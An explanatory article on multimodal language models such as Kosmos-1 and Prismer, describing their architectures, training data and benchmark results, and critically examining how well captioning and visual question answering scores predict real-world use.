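# Multimodal language models from Kosmos-1 and Prismer onwards: what they can do, how they are evaluated, and how well benchmarks predict real use

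## What multimodal language models are and how they are tested

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, together with text and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask how large the tip was, and it writes an answer. General assistants such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 accept images this way. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists uses for these models that range from assistive technology to medical image analysis.

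Developers describe how good a multimodal language model is by its scores on standard tests, many of which ask it to describe an image or answer a question about one. Users want to know how well the model will handle their own pictures, which is slightly different. In *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) think that models get impressive leaderboard scores but give users an inconsistent experience. The paper is a short position piece with no measurements of its own, so it doesn't establish how large the gap between scores and experience is or what causes it.

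### From photograph to answer

Most of these models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connecting module and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). For example, Gemma 3, a Google model, might be given a picture of a pizza on a table and asked, "How many slices of pizza are there?" *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail how Gemma 3 works.

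Gemma 3 takes the photograph at 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it starts as 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. Treating an image as a sequence of patches, much like a sentence's sequence of words, became common after *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could classify images very well from patches alone.

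In the encoder's later layers, each patch's vector picks up information from all the other patches. A patch of brown crust may look like a patch of table, but after these layers its vector can reflect the pizza around it.

The connecting module then pools the 4,096 vectors into 256 and converts each one to the length that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, are all the language model receives of the photograph. With only one token for every sixteen patches, fine detail such as the small print on a menu may be lost.

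Finally the language model takes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next text token (a word or a piece of one), adds a likely one to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. As Vo explains, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each worked out from the image and everything written so far. For an answer of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, that gives

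$$P(\text{answer}) = P(a \mid V, q) \times P(b \mid V, q, a) \times P(c \mid V, q, a, b)$$

where *q* is the question and *V* stands for the visual tokens. The photograph enters only through *V*, and nothing in the formula guarantees that *V* makes much difference. A language model has absorbed so much text that it can often produce a plausible answer with no picture at all. Li and colleagues give the standard example: asked for the colour of a banana in an image, earlier models frequently answered "yellow", because bananas in their training data were mostly yellow. Nobody would notice the fault in a test that contained only yellow bananas.

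Researchers call a regularity of this kind, which lets a model guess an answer without using the image, a language prior. An answer is grounded when it depends on the relevant content of the image. A hallucination is a model's statement about an image that the image does not support. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the priors their model inherited from its language model are usually helpful but may contribute to hallucinations and ungrounded guesses.

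Designs differ mostly in the connecting module. LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a single linear layer, about the simplest connection possible. Flamingo reduces any image to 64 visual tokens, which feed into the language model through extra layers inserted between its own. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token, so a larger image yields more tokens. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained this connecting network on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, with the other two parts frozen. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens.

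Much of the visual input is dispensable in a model's later layers. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 and a closely related model to discard 80% of their visual tokens after the first few layers. Both kept 90 to 96% of their scores on questions about charts and about text in photographs, partly because the remaining tokens had already absorbed information from the discarded ones. Many questions also concern only a small part of a picture. For example, a few labels and the ends of some bars can be enough to read a value off a chart.

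### From CLIP to general assistants

The modern line of work starts around 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP scores how similar an image and a text are, so it can pick the best label from a list. As Alayrac and colleagues point out, it cannot generate text, so it cannot caption an image or answer an open-ended question about one. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) could do both because it connected a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model with 70 billion parameters.

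Kosmos-1 and Prismer followed in early 2023. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft trained Kosmos-1 on text and images together. Prismer joins several specialised vision models to a language model. Both are small and old by current standards. Qwen3-VL, from November 2025, accepts long documents and video and can operate software through its on-screen interface. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), its successor Qwen3.5 was trained on interleaved text, images and video from the start.

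The tests have been replaced more slowly than the models. In November 2026, Gu and colleagues still reported results on VQAv2 and VizWiz, two question-answering datasets that Huang and colleagues had used to test Kosmos-1.

### The two tasks

Image captioning is the task of describing an image in one or more sentences. A caption for the pizza photograph could be "a sliced pizza on a wooden table". The best-known captioning dataset is *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which has five captions by different people for each training image, because an image has no single correct description. Formulas score a model's caption by comparing it with human captions like these.

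Visual question answering, or VQA, is the task of answering a written question about an image, like the one about the slices. That question comes from *VQA* by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), who set up the task in its present form. They collected more than 600,000 questions on about 205,000 photographs, with ten people answering each question. They considered captioning a weak test because a rough grasp of the scene and some statistics about which words go together were enough to produce a reasonable caption. Their data partly support this, since people who saw a human-written caption instead of the photograph scored only 57% on the questions, against 83% for people who saw the photograph.

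Agrawal and colleagues collected their questions by showing paid online workers a picture and asking them to stump a "smart robot" with a question any human could easily answer. The workers could already see the answer and had no use for it, unlike a blind person who photographs a tin to find out what is in it. The questions were also short, and the answers were easy to mark because 89% were a single word and 38% were "yes" or "no".

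The same model can do both captioning and visual question answering (VQA), because the prompt determines which task it performs. For captions, Huang and colleagues had Kosmos-1 continue the words "An image of". For VQA, they gave it the question and had it fill in the answer.

### Benchmarks and test settings

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In VQAv2, the 2017 successor to the original VQA dataset, the task is answering questions about photographs. The metric is VQA accuracy, which gives an answer credit according to how many human annotators gave the same one. The phenomenon is something like visual understanding, which, unlike the task and the metric, nobody can observe directly.

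The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how much help it has. In zero-shot testing the model sees no solved examples of the task. In few-shot testing the prompt includes a few solved examples, but the model itself does not change. Fine-tuned means that developers trained the model further on the task beforehand, often with hundreds of thousands of examples. Alayrac and colleagues tested their largest Flamingo model on VQAv2 in each of these ways:

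| Setting | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.3% |
| Few-shot, 4 examples | 63.1% |
| Few-shot, 32 examples | 67.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 82.0% |

That is a spread of almost 26 points for one model, larger than many reported gaps between rival models. Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompt contained two solved examples with their images removed, which Huang and colleagues do not count as true zero-shot. For the fine-tuned result, the developers also retrained the vision encoder to take sharper images, so the gain cannot be credited to the extra examples alone. People who ask an assistant about a photograph usually do so zero-shot, so the fine-tuned score is a poor guide to the results they will get.

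A model's score also depends on whether it writes its own answer, as in an open-ended test, or picks one from a list, as in a multiple-choice test. Agrawal and colleagues made their 18 options fairly hard, but their best model still scored higher in the multiple-choice test (63.09%) than in the open-ended one (58.16%). Some of the wrong options were guesses by people who had not seen the picture, and others were the ten most common answers in the dataset.

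A list of options can also reveal the right answer. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, describes a system that rivalled baseline systems on one benchmark by looking only at the answer options, while the baselines had both the image and the question. According to Bean and colleagues, multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but models can exploit shortcuts in them and few real uses take that form. Free answers are more realistic but harder to evaluate.

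### What a score is evidence for

An eye test for drivers can go wrong in several ways. The examiner may miscount the letters. The driver may have memorised the chart while queuing, so that a correct count reflects memory rather than eyesight. Or the driver may see well in a bright office but still miss a cyclist at dusk.

The memorised chart is a failure of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. The missed cyclist is a failure of predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts performance in later use. Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, as is common in psychology. For multimodal models, separating the two helps because the evidence for each comes from different sources.

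Checking whether a score is right for a given test requires knowing the marking rule, the number of questions, the margin of error and the exact set-up. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt and on how much computation the model may use, and that both often differ from the conditions in real products. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that the standard inference in machine learning is from a test score to performance on new items drawn in the same way. Even a flawless score needs further assumptions to support any broader conclusion.

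The most direct way to check whether a test measures seeing is to remove the image, as Agrawal and colleagues did from the beginning. People who read only the questions scored 41%. A program that read only the questions scored about 50%, because it had learned which answers usually go with which questions. Adding the image raised the score of their best system only to about 58%, so most of that score could be reached without the image. Other experiments alter the image or the answer options and check whether the answers change as they should.

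Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model score well by memorising them. Li and colleagues call it data leakage and trace it to the habit of gathering training and test material from the same parts of the internet, so it can happen without bad faith. Developers can try to filter test material out, as Huang and colleagues did with the text they used for Kosmos-1. But Bean and colleagues describe a subtler form that filtering cannot prevent. When a whole field spends years trying to improve on one benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark. Alayrac and colleagues reported a small case of this. They had used VQAv2 while designing Flamingo, warned that its scores there might be biased, and kept eleven other benchmarks out of the design process to get a less biased estimate.

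Showing that a benchmark score predicts real use requires some record of how models perform in use. Tests built from real users' photographs provide part of that evidence. Votes in which people choose between two models' answers add real preferences, though Li and colleagues warn that voters tend to favour fluent or long answers over accurate ones. Field studies and studies of professionals at work provide the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Checking a new benchmark against an established one is not a reliable substitute, because the established one may be just as faulty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, observes that few if any have been properly validated.

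Some studies of text models have tested directly whether benchmark scores predict other results. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 language models on four popular tests of common sense and then on eight other tasks that should require the same ability, such as keeping track of a character's false beliefs or recognising sarcasm. After allowing for model size and general ability, they found that the benchmark scores helped to predict results consistently across model families for only a few of the eight tasks. Versions of the benchmarks with faulty questions removed or reworded predicted no better than the originals. The eight tasks were themselves small tests, one with only 31 questions, so even this study did not measure how well benchmarks predict real use.

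## Kosmos-1: one model trained on text and images together

Huang and colleagues trained Kosmos-1's language model from scratch on plain text, captioned images and web pages that mix text and images, whereas Flamingo's developers started from a finished language model. They wanted a single next-word predictor to write captions, answer questions, read screenshots and solve visual IQ puzzles. They tested it on 21 datasets, and it did much better on some than on others.

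### How an image enters the text

Kosmos-1 scales every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Its vision encoder, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, divides the image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, compared with 4,096 patches in Gemma 3. The encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Huang and colleagues froze all of CLIP except its last layer, so only the language model was trained from scratch.

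A module called a resampler, which Huang and colleagues took over from Flamingo, then reduces the 256 vectors to 64 visual tokens. It contains 64 learned query vectors, the same ones for every image. For each query, it computes a weighted average of all the patches, with the most weight on the patches that match the query best. Leaving out some details, the visual token for query $q_i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

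where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are two learned transformations of the vector for patch *j*, and *d* is the length of $k_j$. The weights for each query add up to one. Every image yields exactly 64 tokens, whether it shows a blank wall or a page of small print.

The 64 tokens then go into the text between markers for the start and end of the image, and the decoder (the language model itself) processes them in the same sequence as the words. A web page, for example, might become a paragraph, 64 visual tokens and another paragraph. The decoder has 24 layers and about 1.3 billion parameters, and the vision components bring the total to about 1.6 billion.

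In training, the model learns to predict the next token, but only text tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t \in T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the set of positions that hold text, while the earlier tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ can include visual ones. So Kosmos-1 never has to predict an image, but it can lower its loss by using one. In the caption "a sliced pizza on a wooden table", the word "pizza" is hard to guess without the photograph, so training pushes the resampler to pass on evidence of pizza. The word "table" is easy to guess after "pizza on a wooden", so using the picture lowers the loss much less, which is one way a language prior can survive training on images.

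### Training data

Kosmos-1 was trained on about 360 billion tokens, in 300,000 batches of 1.2 million each. Each batch had about 0.5 million tokens of plain text from web pages, books, news and Wikipedia, 0.5 million from captioned images, and 0.2 million from web pages with text and images interleaved. The captioned images came mostly from large web collections such as LAION-2B, whose captions are the alt text web pages supply for their images. For the interleaved data, Huang and colleagues filtered 2 billion web pages down to about 71 million and kept at most five images from each. They included this data partly to improve few-shot performance, since a few-shot prompt also alternates images and text.

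Each batch contained 6,144 image-caption pairs, averaging about 81 tokens each. The image took up 64 of those tokens, which left about 15 for the caption, enough for a short sentence. Over all of training, the model saw about 1.8 billion such pairs, which gave it a lot of practice at the kind of output used in captioning benchmarks.

After the main training, Huang and colleagues instruction-tuned the model, training it further on written instructions paired with good responses. They used about 68,000 machine-generated examples and 54,000 from the existing FLANv2 collection. None of the examples contained an image.

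### Captions and questions

The main results are zero-shot. The table below gives CIDEr scores for the two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and VQA accuracy in per cent for VQAv2 and VizWiz. CIDEr is based on overlap with human captions and can go above 100. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

| Model | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
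| Kosmos-1 (1.6 billion parameters) | 84.7 | 67.1 | 51.0 | 29.2 |
| Flamingo, 3 billion | 73.0 | 60.6 | 49.2 | 28.9 |
| Flamingo, 9 billion | 79.4 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 28.8 |
| Flamingo, 80 billion | 84.3 | 67.2 | 56.3 | 31.6 |

Huang and colleagues compared Kosmos-1 only with the two smaller Flamingo models. The last row, for the largest Flamingo, comes from Alayrac and colleagues. Leaving out that model made Kosmos-1 look less impressive on captions, where it matched the largest Flamingo with a fiftieth of the parameters and without the two text-only examples in Flamingo's prompt. It made Kosmos-1 look better on questions, where the largest Flamingo led by 5.3 points on VQAv2 and 2.4 on VizWiz. A model that captions well evidently does not always answer questions equally well, perhaps because a caption can stick to whatever is obvious in the picture, while a question can be about any detail.

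Solved examples in the prompt improved Kosmos-1's scores unevenly. On VizWiz, accuracy rose from 29.2% with no examples to 39.0% with eight. On VQAv2 it hardly changed, ending at 51.4%, while the 9-billion-parameter Flamingo's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 58.0%. Kosmos-1's COCO score rose to 101.7 with four examples, then fell to 96.7 with eight. The fall might be because an eight-example prompt has nine images, more than any web page in the training data. However, Alayrac and colleagues trained their Flamingo models with at most five images per sequence, and those models could still benefit from as many as 32 examples.

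Huang and colleagues concluded from the zero-shot VizWiz result that Kosmos-1 had "higher accuracy and robustness" than the two smaller Flamingo models. Its lead over the better of them was 0.3 points, and the paper gives no margin of error. For two models that each get about 29% of *n* questions right, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.29 \times 0.71}{n}}$$

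With 10,000 questions that comes to 0.64 points, so the 95% margin is about 1.3 points either way. It would take roughly 175,000 questions to distinguish a 0.3-point lead from chance, and even the training portion of VizWiz has only about 20,000. This calculation treats every answer as either right or wrong and the two models' mistakes as unrelated. Models often fail on the same questions, which narrows the margin. But on a 10,000-question test, the two models would have to be right or wrong together on about 98% of the questions for a 0.3-point lead to exceed the margin.

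The lead also depended on the number of examples in the prompt and on instruction tuning. With eight examples, the 9-billion-parameter Flamingo was ahead by 0.4 points. Without instruction tuning, Kosmos-1 scored 27.9%, below both smaller Flamingos. These results show at most that Kosmos-1 did about as well on VizWiz as models two to six times its size. That is respectable for a small model, but all of them got most of the questions wrong.

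### Transfer between language and vision

The instruction tuning contained no pictures, so any effect on picture tasks had to carry over from language. Huang and colleagues tested Kosmos-1 with and without it:

| Test | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 87.6 | 84.7 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| VQAv2 | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| VizWiz | 27.9% | 29.2% |
| Raven puzzles | 26% | 22% |

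The biggest gain was 4.3 points on VQAv2. The model probably became better at giving the kind of answer the question called for, since the tuning can't have taught it anything new about what pizzas or bicycles look like. VQA accuracy therefore partly measures skill at following instructions. The paper's discussion of transfer lists the three gains but not the loss of 2.9 points on COCO. The model also solved two fewer Raven puzzles, which could easily be chance.

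To test transfer from images to language, Huang and colleagues trained a text-only language model on the same text corpora and asked both models about everyday objects without showing them pictures. Kosmos-1 got 76.1% right on one set of questions about the usual colours of things and 73.1% on another, compared with 61.4% and 63.4% for the text-only model. On whether one object is larger than another, Kosmos-1 led by only 1.5 points, or about seven of 486 pairs.

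Huang and colleagues attribute these gains to visual knowledge. That is plausible, but Kosmos-1 was also trained on billions of tokens of captions and web text that the other model never received, and captions often mention colours. A fairer comparison would have trained the text-only model on the same captions without their images. Knowing the usual colours of things also has a drawback for visual question answering, because it strengthens the language prior.

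Training on images as well as text did little harm to Kosmos-1's language skills. Across eight text tasks, it averaged 60.5% zero-shot, compared with 61.1% for the text-only model. With four examples, Kosmos-1 averaged 62.2% and the text-only model 61.8%.

### Reading text in images

Huang and colleagues suggested that models like Kosmos-1 could read a screen directly or read numbers from a receipt. Their own results on web pages were less encouraging. The questions came from the WebSRC dataset, and an answer counted as an exact match only if it was identical to the reference answer.

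| Model and input | Exact match | F1 (partial credit for shared words) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, with the page's text | 7.6% | 17.9% |
| Kosmos-1, with text and screenshot | 15.8% | 31.3% |
| Kosmos-1, with screenshot only | 3.8% | 10.6% |

Kosmos-1 gave the exact answer less than 4% of the time from the screenshot alone. This is not surprising, because a whole web page shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels is mostly illegible, even to a person. When both models had the page's text and Kosmos-1 also had the screenshot, it did much better than the text-only model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the layout and style visible in the screenshot. But they did not test Kosmos-1 on the text without the screenshot, so some of the gain could come from differences in how the two models were trained.

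It did better on short texts in images. In one test, the model sees a sentence from a film review as a picture and must judge whether the opinion is positive or negative. Kosmos-1 got 67.1% right, compared with 64.0% for CLIP on its own and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 72.9% when Huang and colleagues had the model describe the picture in detail and added that description to the question. On a test of spotting hateful memes, Kosmos-1 scored 63.9 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and a perfect model gets 100. The 9-billion-parameter Flamingo scored 57.0, even though its prompt included the words in the meme as text.

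### Naming things

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, many of them specific, such as breeds of dog. Huang and colleagues prompted Kosmos-1 with "The photo of the" and counted its answer as correct only if it exactly matched the category name. The model was right 4.0% of the time when it could generate any text, and 38.1% of the time when they restricted its output to the 1,000 category names. GIT, an earlier Microsoft model, scored 1.9% and 33.5% under the same two conditions.

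Both settings used the same pictures and model, so most of the difference must come from wording. A model that calls a beagle a dog scores zero in the free setting, although many users would accept the answer. The restricted setting is too lenient, because someone who photographs an unknown object has no list of a thousand candidates to supply. Neither figure measures how often Kosmos-1 would give a person a useful name. Huang and colleagues left the ImageNet results out of the main text when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference later in 2023.

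Huang and colleagues got a much clearer result from a small experiment with three pairs of similar-looking bird species, such as the gentoo penguin and the royal penguin, using 20 pictures of each species. When the prompt contained only the two names, Kosmos-1 picked the right one for 74 of the 120 pictures (61.7%). When the prompt also described each bird, for example saying that the royal penguin has a white face and a yellow crown, it was right for 108 (90.0%).

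That gain is far too large to be luck, even with 120 pictures. It shows that Kosmos-1 could connect a written description with features of an image, at least for six species with distinctive markings. This is of limited help to a birdwatcher, because someone who already has the two candidates and their distinguishing marks can usually identify the bird by looking at it.

### The Raven test

The paper's boldest claim concerns Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of nonverbal reasoning. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one piece missing, and the solver has to choose the piece that completes the pattern. Huang and colleagues collected 50 puzzles, each with six candidate pieces, from websites.

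The researchers gave Kosmos-1 the pictures in the grid one by one, followed by a candidate piece and the question "Is it correct?" They repeated this for all six candidates and took the one with the highest probability of "Yes" as the model's answer. Kosmos-1 scored 22% with instruction tuning and 26% without it, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The paper concludes that Kosmos-1 "is able to perceive abstract conceptual patterns in a nonverbal context". The Decoder's *Microsoft's KOSMOS-1 is a multimodal step toward more general AI* also reported that the model did better than chance.

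On 50 puzzles, 22% means 11 right answers and 26% means 13. Pure guessing gets 8.3 right on average, but some guessers are luckier than others. The probability that a guesser gets at least *k* right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{50} \binom{50}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^i \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{50-i}$$

Someone guessing at random would have about a 20% chance of matching or beating the tuned model's 11 right answers, and about a 6% chance for the untuned model's 13. By the usual 5% standard, a model needs at least 14 right answers to rule out guessing. Huang and colleagues also tested two versions of the model, which gave them two chances of a lucky score. The NeurIPS version of the paper reports only the 22% score, with the same conclusion.

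Kosmos-1 may have had some real ability, or it may have been guessing. The test was too small to tell, since the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 50 runs from about 13% to 35%. Other researchers still used the test to rank models. *Enhance Reasoning Ability of Visual-Language Models via Large Language Models* (2023) reports a score of 27% against 22% for Kosmos-1, a difference of two or three puzzles. A single run over the 50 puzzles can't produce a score of 27%, because each puzzle is worth two percentage points.

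Another weakness of the puzzles is that simple arithmetic on image vectors solves many of them, as Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Suppose a two-by-two puzzle has pictures *A* and *B* in the top row and *C* below *A*. One rule uses CLIP to turn each picture into a vector, computes *C* + *B* − *A*, and chooses the candidate whose vector is closest to the result. Rules of this kind solved 48% of the 50 puzzles. On a larger set of computer-generated puzzles they scored 9.9%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so they are not a general method of reasoning.

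Kosmos-1's vision encoder is also a CLIP model. Similar image vectors evidently held enough information to solve about half of the 50 puzzles, but Kosmos-1 did not use it effectively. Because vector arithmetic can solve that many, even a high score on these puzzles would be weak evidence of abstract reasoning.

Ahrabian and colleagues also had graduate students read some models' explanations. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of late 2023, chose the right piece in 36% of the puzzles, well above chance. But in 10% of all the puzzles, it chose the right piece for the wrong reasons.

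More recent models still do worse on such puzzles as pictures than as text. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 140 picture puzzles and 200 puzzles made of letters and other symbols. The models generally did better on the symbols. People did better on the pictures, averaging 81% in an earlier study, compared with about 44% on the symbols in a pilot with groups of nine. The symbol puzzles were new, not translations of the pictures, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that much of the models' difficulty with Raven puzzles comes from extracting the pattern from the picture.

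### Later Kosmos models

Microsoft's later Kosmos models each added a skill. In *Kosmos-2*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the architecture and taught the model to point at things. They divided the image into a 32-by-32 grid, gave each cell its own token, and trained on about 91 million images in which boxes link phrases to objects. Asked to locate a phrase such as "a blue hard hat", Kosmos-2 put its first box in the right place 79% of the time on one standard test. Its scores on the older tasks barely changed. With neither model instruction-tuned, Kosmos-2 scored 1.5 points higher than Kosmos-1 on Flickr30k and 1.1 points lower on VQAv2, so those two benchmarks did not reflect the main improvement.

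Lv, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Kosmos-2.5*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 357 million document pages to read small print. They replaced the CLIP encoder, which takes images of a fixed size, with one that accepts images of varying shape and resolution. Pan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Kosmos-G*, connected a Kosmos-1-type model to the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures from a mixture of text and images.

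Several of Kosmos-1's design choices are still in use in 2025 and 2026. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL also put visual tokens and words into one sequence, and Qwen3.5 also trained on interleaved text and images. But the tight limits on image input have loosened. Gemma 3 takes sixteen times as many pixels as Kosmos-1 and passes four times as many visual tokens to the language model. Neither Gemma 3 nor Qwen3-VL uses a resampler with learned queries, and Qwen3-VL's developers trained the whole vision encoder, whereas Huang and colleagues updated only the last layer of Kosmos-1's encoder.

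## Prismer: joining specialised vision models to a language model

Kosmos-1 learned its visual skills from captions and web pages, starting from little more than a CLIP encoder. In March 2023, a group mostly from NVIDIA and Imperial College London instead used vision models that other researchers had already trained to judge depth, find objects or spot text. In *Prismer*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) froze these models and trained only the parts that connect them to a language model.

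Using specialist models reduces how much the combined model has to learn from captions. Captions rarely mention how far away things are, so a model needs many of them to learn about distance. A specialist can learn about distance from depth measurements instead, with a network designed for that task. The combined model then only has to learn how to use the specialists' outputs.

### Six specialists and their outputs

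Prismer has six specialists, which Liu and colleagues call task experts. Each one labels every pixel of the photograph:

| Specialist | Label for each pixel | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How far away the surface is | 123 million |
| Surface normals | Which way the surface faces | 72 million |
| Edges | Whether an outline runs through it | 35 million |
| Object detection | The name of the object | 120 million |
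| Segmentation | The kind of thing or background | 215 million |
| Text detection | The word written there | 89 million |

The outputs must take a common form before one network can process them all. Liu and colleagues turn each into an image-like tensor, a grid with the picture's height and width and a fixed number of values per pixel. Depth and edge maps have one value per pixel, and surface normals have three because a direction in space needs three coordinates.

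Words are harder to fit into a grid, so Liu and colleagues look up the vector that CLIP's text model gives each label, shorten it to 64 numbers, and copy it to every pixel the label covers. In the pizza photograph, every pixel of the pizza would carry the same 64 numbers for "pizza". Where two objects overlap, the depth map helps determine which label each pixel gets. Each object also gets its own vector, so two pizzas side by side don't merge into one.

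### The connecting parts

Each specialist's grid passes through five small convolutional layers, which give the vectors in every grid the same length. The grids then go to the Experts Resampler, which works like the resampler in Kosmos-1. It has 64 learned queries, so it always produces 64 tokens in total, whether there are two specialists or six.

Without this step, the amount of computation would grow quickly, because a transformer compares every token with every other. If each of the six specialists added as many tokens as the photograph, the vision encoder would make 49 times as many comparisons.

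The photograph's own tokens skip the resampler. When Liu and colleagues sent them through it too, in a small-scale version of the model, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 72.8% to 65.1%. Kosmos-1 also uses a resampler to reduce the whole photograph to 64 tokens, but the two models differ in so many other respects that the result can't be applied directly to Kosmos-1.

The larger Prismer has the same CLIP vision encoder as Kosmos-1. Its language model is RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, with added cross-attention layers through which each word can draw on the image features. Both are almost entirely frozen. To adapt them to their new task, Liu and colleagues insert a small trainable module, called an adaptor, into every layer. If *h* is the vector for one token, the adaptor computes, leaving out minor details,

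$$h' = h + W_2 \left(\max(0,\, W_1 h)\right)^2$$

where $W_1$ maps the vector to a shorter one and $W_2$ maps it back to its old length. Both matrices start close to zero, so at first $h'$ is almost the same as $h$ and the frozen networks work as they did before. Training then changes them gradually.

Prismer's training loss has the same form as Kosmos-1's, but the model predicts each caption token from the earlier caption tokens, the photograph's tokens and the 64 tokens from the specialists. The loss doesn't require the model to use the specialists' tokens. If the photograph alone is enough to predict the caption, training does little to teach the model to use a depth map.

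The larger model has 1.6 billion parameters, of which 654 million belong to the specialists. Liu and colleagues trained only 360 million, a little over a fifth of the total, and froze the rest. Training all the parameters except the specialists' lowered the small-scale version's VQAv2 accuracy from 72.8% to 68.1%, probably because training on a small dataset overwrote what the backbones had learned from much larger ones.

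### How little data Prismer really needed

Liu and colleagues trained Prismer on 12.7 million image-text pairs and say that it competes with models trained on up to a hundred times as much data. Training the larger model took eight days on 32 V100 graphics processors.

Prismer's 12.7 million training pairs are a small dataset, but they cover only the last stage of the work. The count leaves out the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used for CLIP and all the labelled images used to train the specialists. BLIP, an existing captioning model, had also filtered and rewritten the captions for the web images. The paper compares Prismer with BLIP too, and lists BLIP with 129 million training pairs. So 12.7 million is a fair estimate of the data needed by a team that can download everything else for free, but a much weaker guide to how much data a model needs to acquire these skills.

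### Scores with and without the specialists

Liu and colleagues built PrismerZ, which has the same backbones but no specialists or resampler, to find out what the specialists contribute. The table shows results after fine-tuning, which is one reason they aren't comparable with Kosmos-1's zero-shot scores. NoCaps is a captioning test that includes many objects that COCO's captions don't mention.

| Model | COCO (CIDEr) | NoCaps (CIDEr) | VQAv2 |
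|---|---|---|---|
| PrismerZ, small | 133.7 | 107.5 | 76.6% |
| Prismer, small | 135.1 | 109.1 | 76.8% |
| PrismerZ, large | 135.7 | 111.8 | 77.5% |
| Prismer, large | 136.5 | 112.9 | 78.4% |

Adding the specialists raised the large model's score by 0.8 points on COCO and 0.9 on VQAv2. The VQAv2 test has about 107,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a 0.9-point gain, though it could explain the small model's 0.2. The paper gives one score per model, so it is unclear how much a second training run would have differed. Prismer also had 90 million more trainable parameters than PrismerZ, which may account for some of the gain.

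Liu and colleagues point to a bigger effect on the NoCaps pictures that are least like COCO, where the specialists raised the small model's score from 105.8 to 111.7. But they raised the large model's score only from 112.8 to 113.5. The large model's stronger vision encoder seems to have made most of their help unnecessary. Liu and colleagues credit the backbones with most of Prismer's performance.

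The paper also reports a "zero-shot" COCO score of 129.7 for the large model, compared with 84.3 for the largest Flamingo. Here "zero-shot" means only that the model had no further fine-tuning after its main training, which already included COCO captions.

### Does each specialist add its own knowledge?

The gains were larger on two narrower tests. In Visual Spatial Reasoning, the model judges whether a caption describes a spatial relation in the picture correctly, so guessing gives about 50%. Text-VQA asks questions about writing in photographs. Liu and colleagues tried the large model with no specialists, with each one alone and with all six, without training it on either test:

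| Specialists | Spatial reasoning | Text-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (PrismerZ) | 65.6% | 22.6% |
| Depth | 68.4% | 27.4% |
| Surface normals | 68.3% | 28.0% |
| Edges | 67.8% | 28.2% |
| Segmentation | 68.4% | 27.8% |
| Text detection | 67.2% | 28.4% |
| Object detection | 68.3% | 28.4% |
| All six | 68.7% | 28.8% |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as each specialist helping where one would expect, with depth important for spatial reasoning, text detection for reading, and object detection for both.

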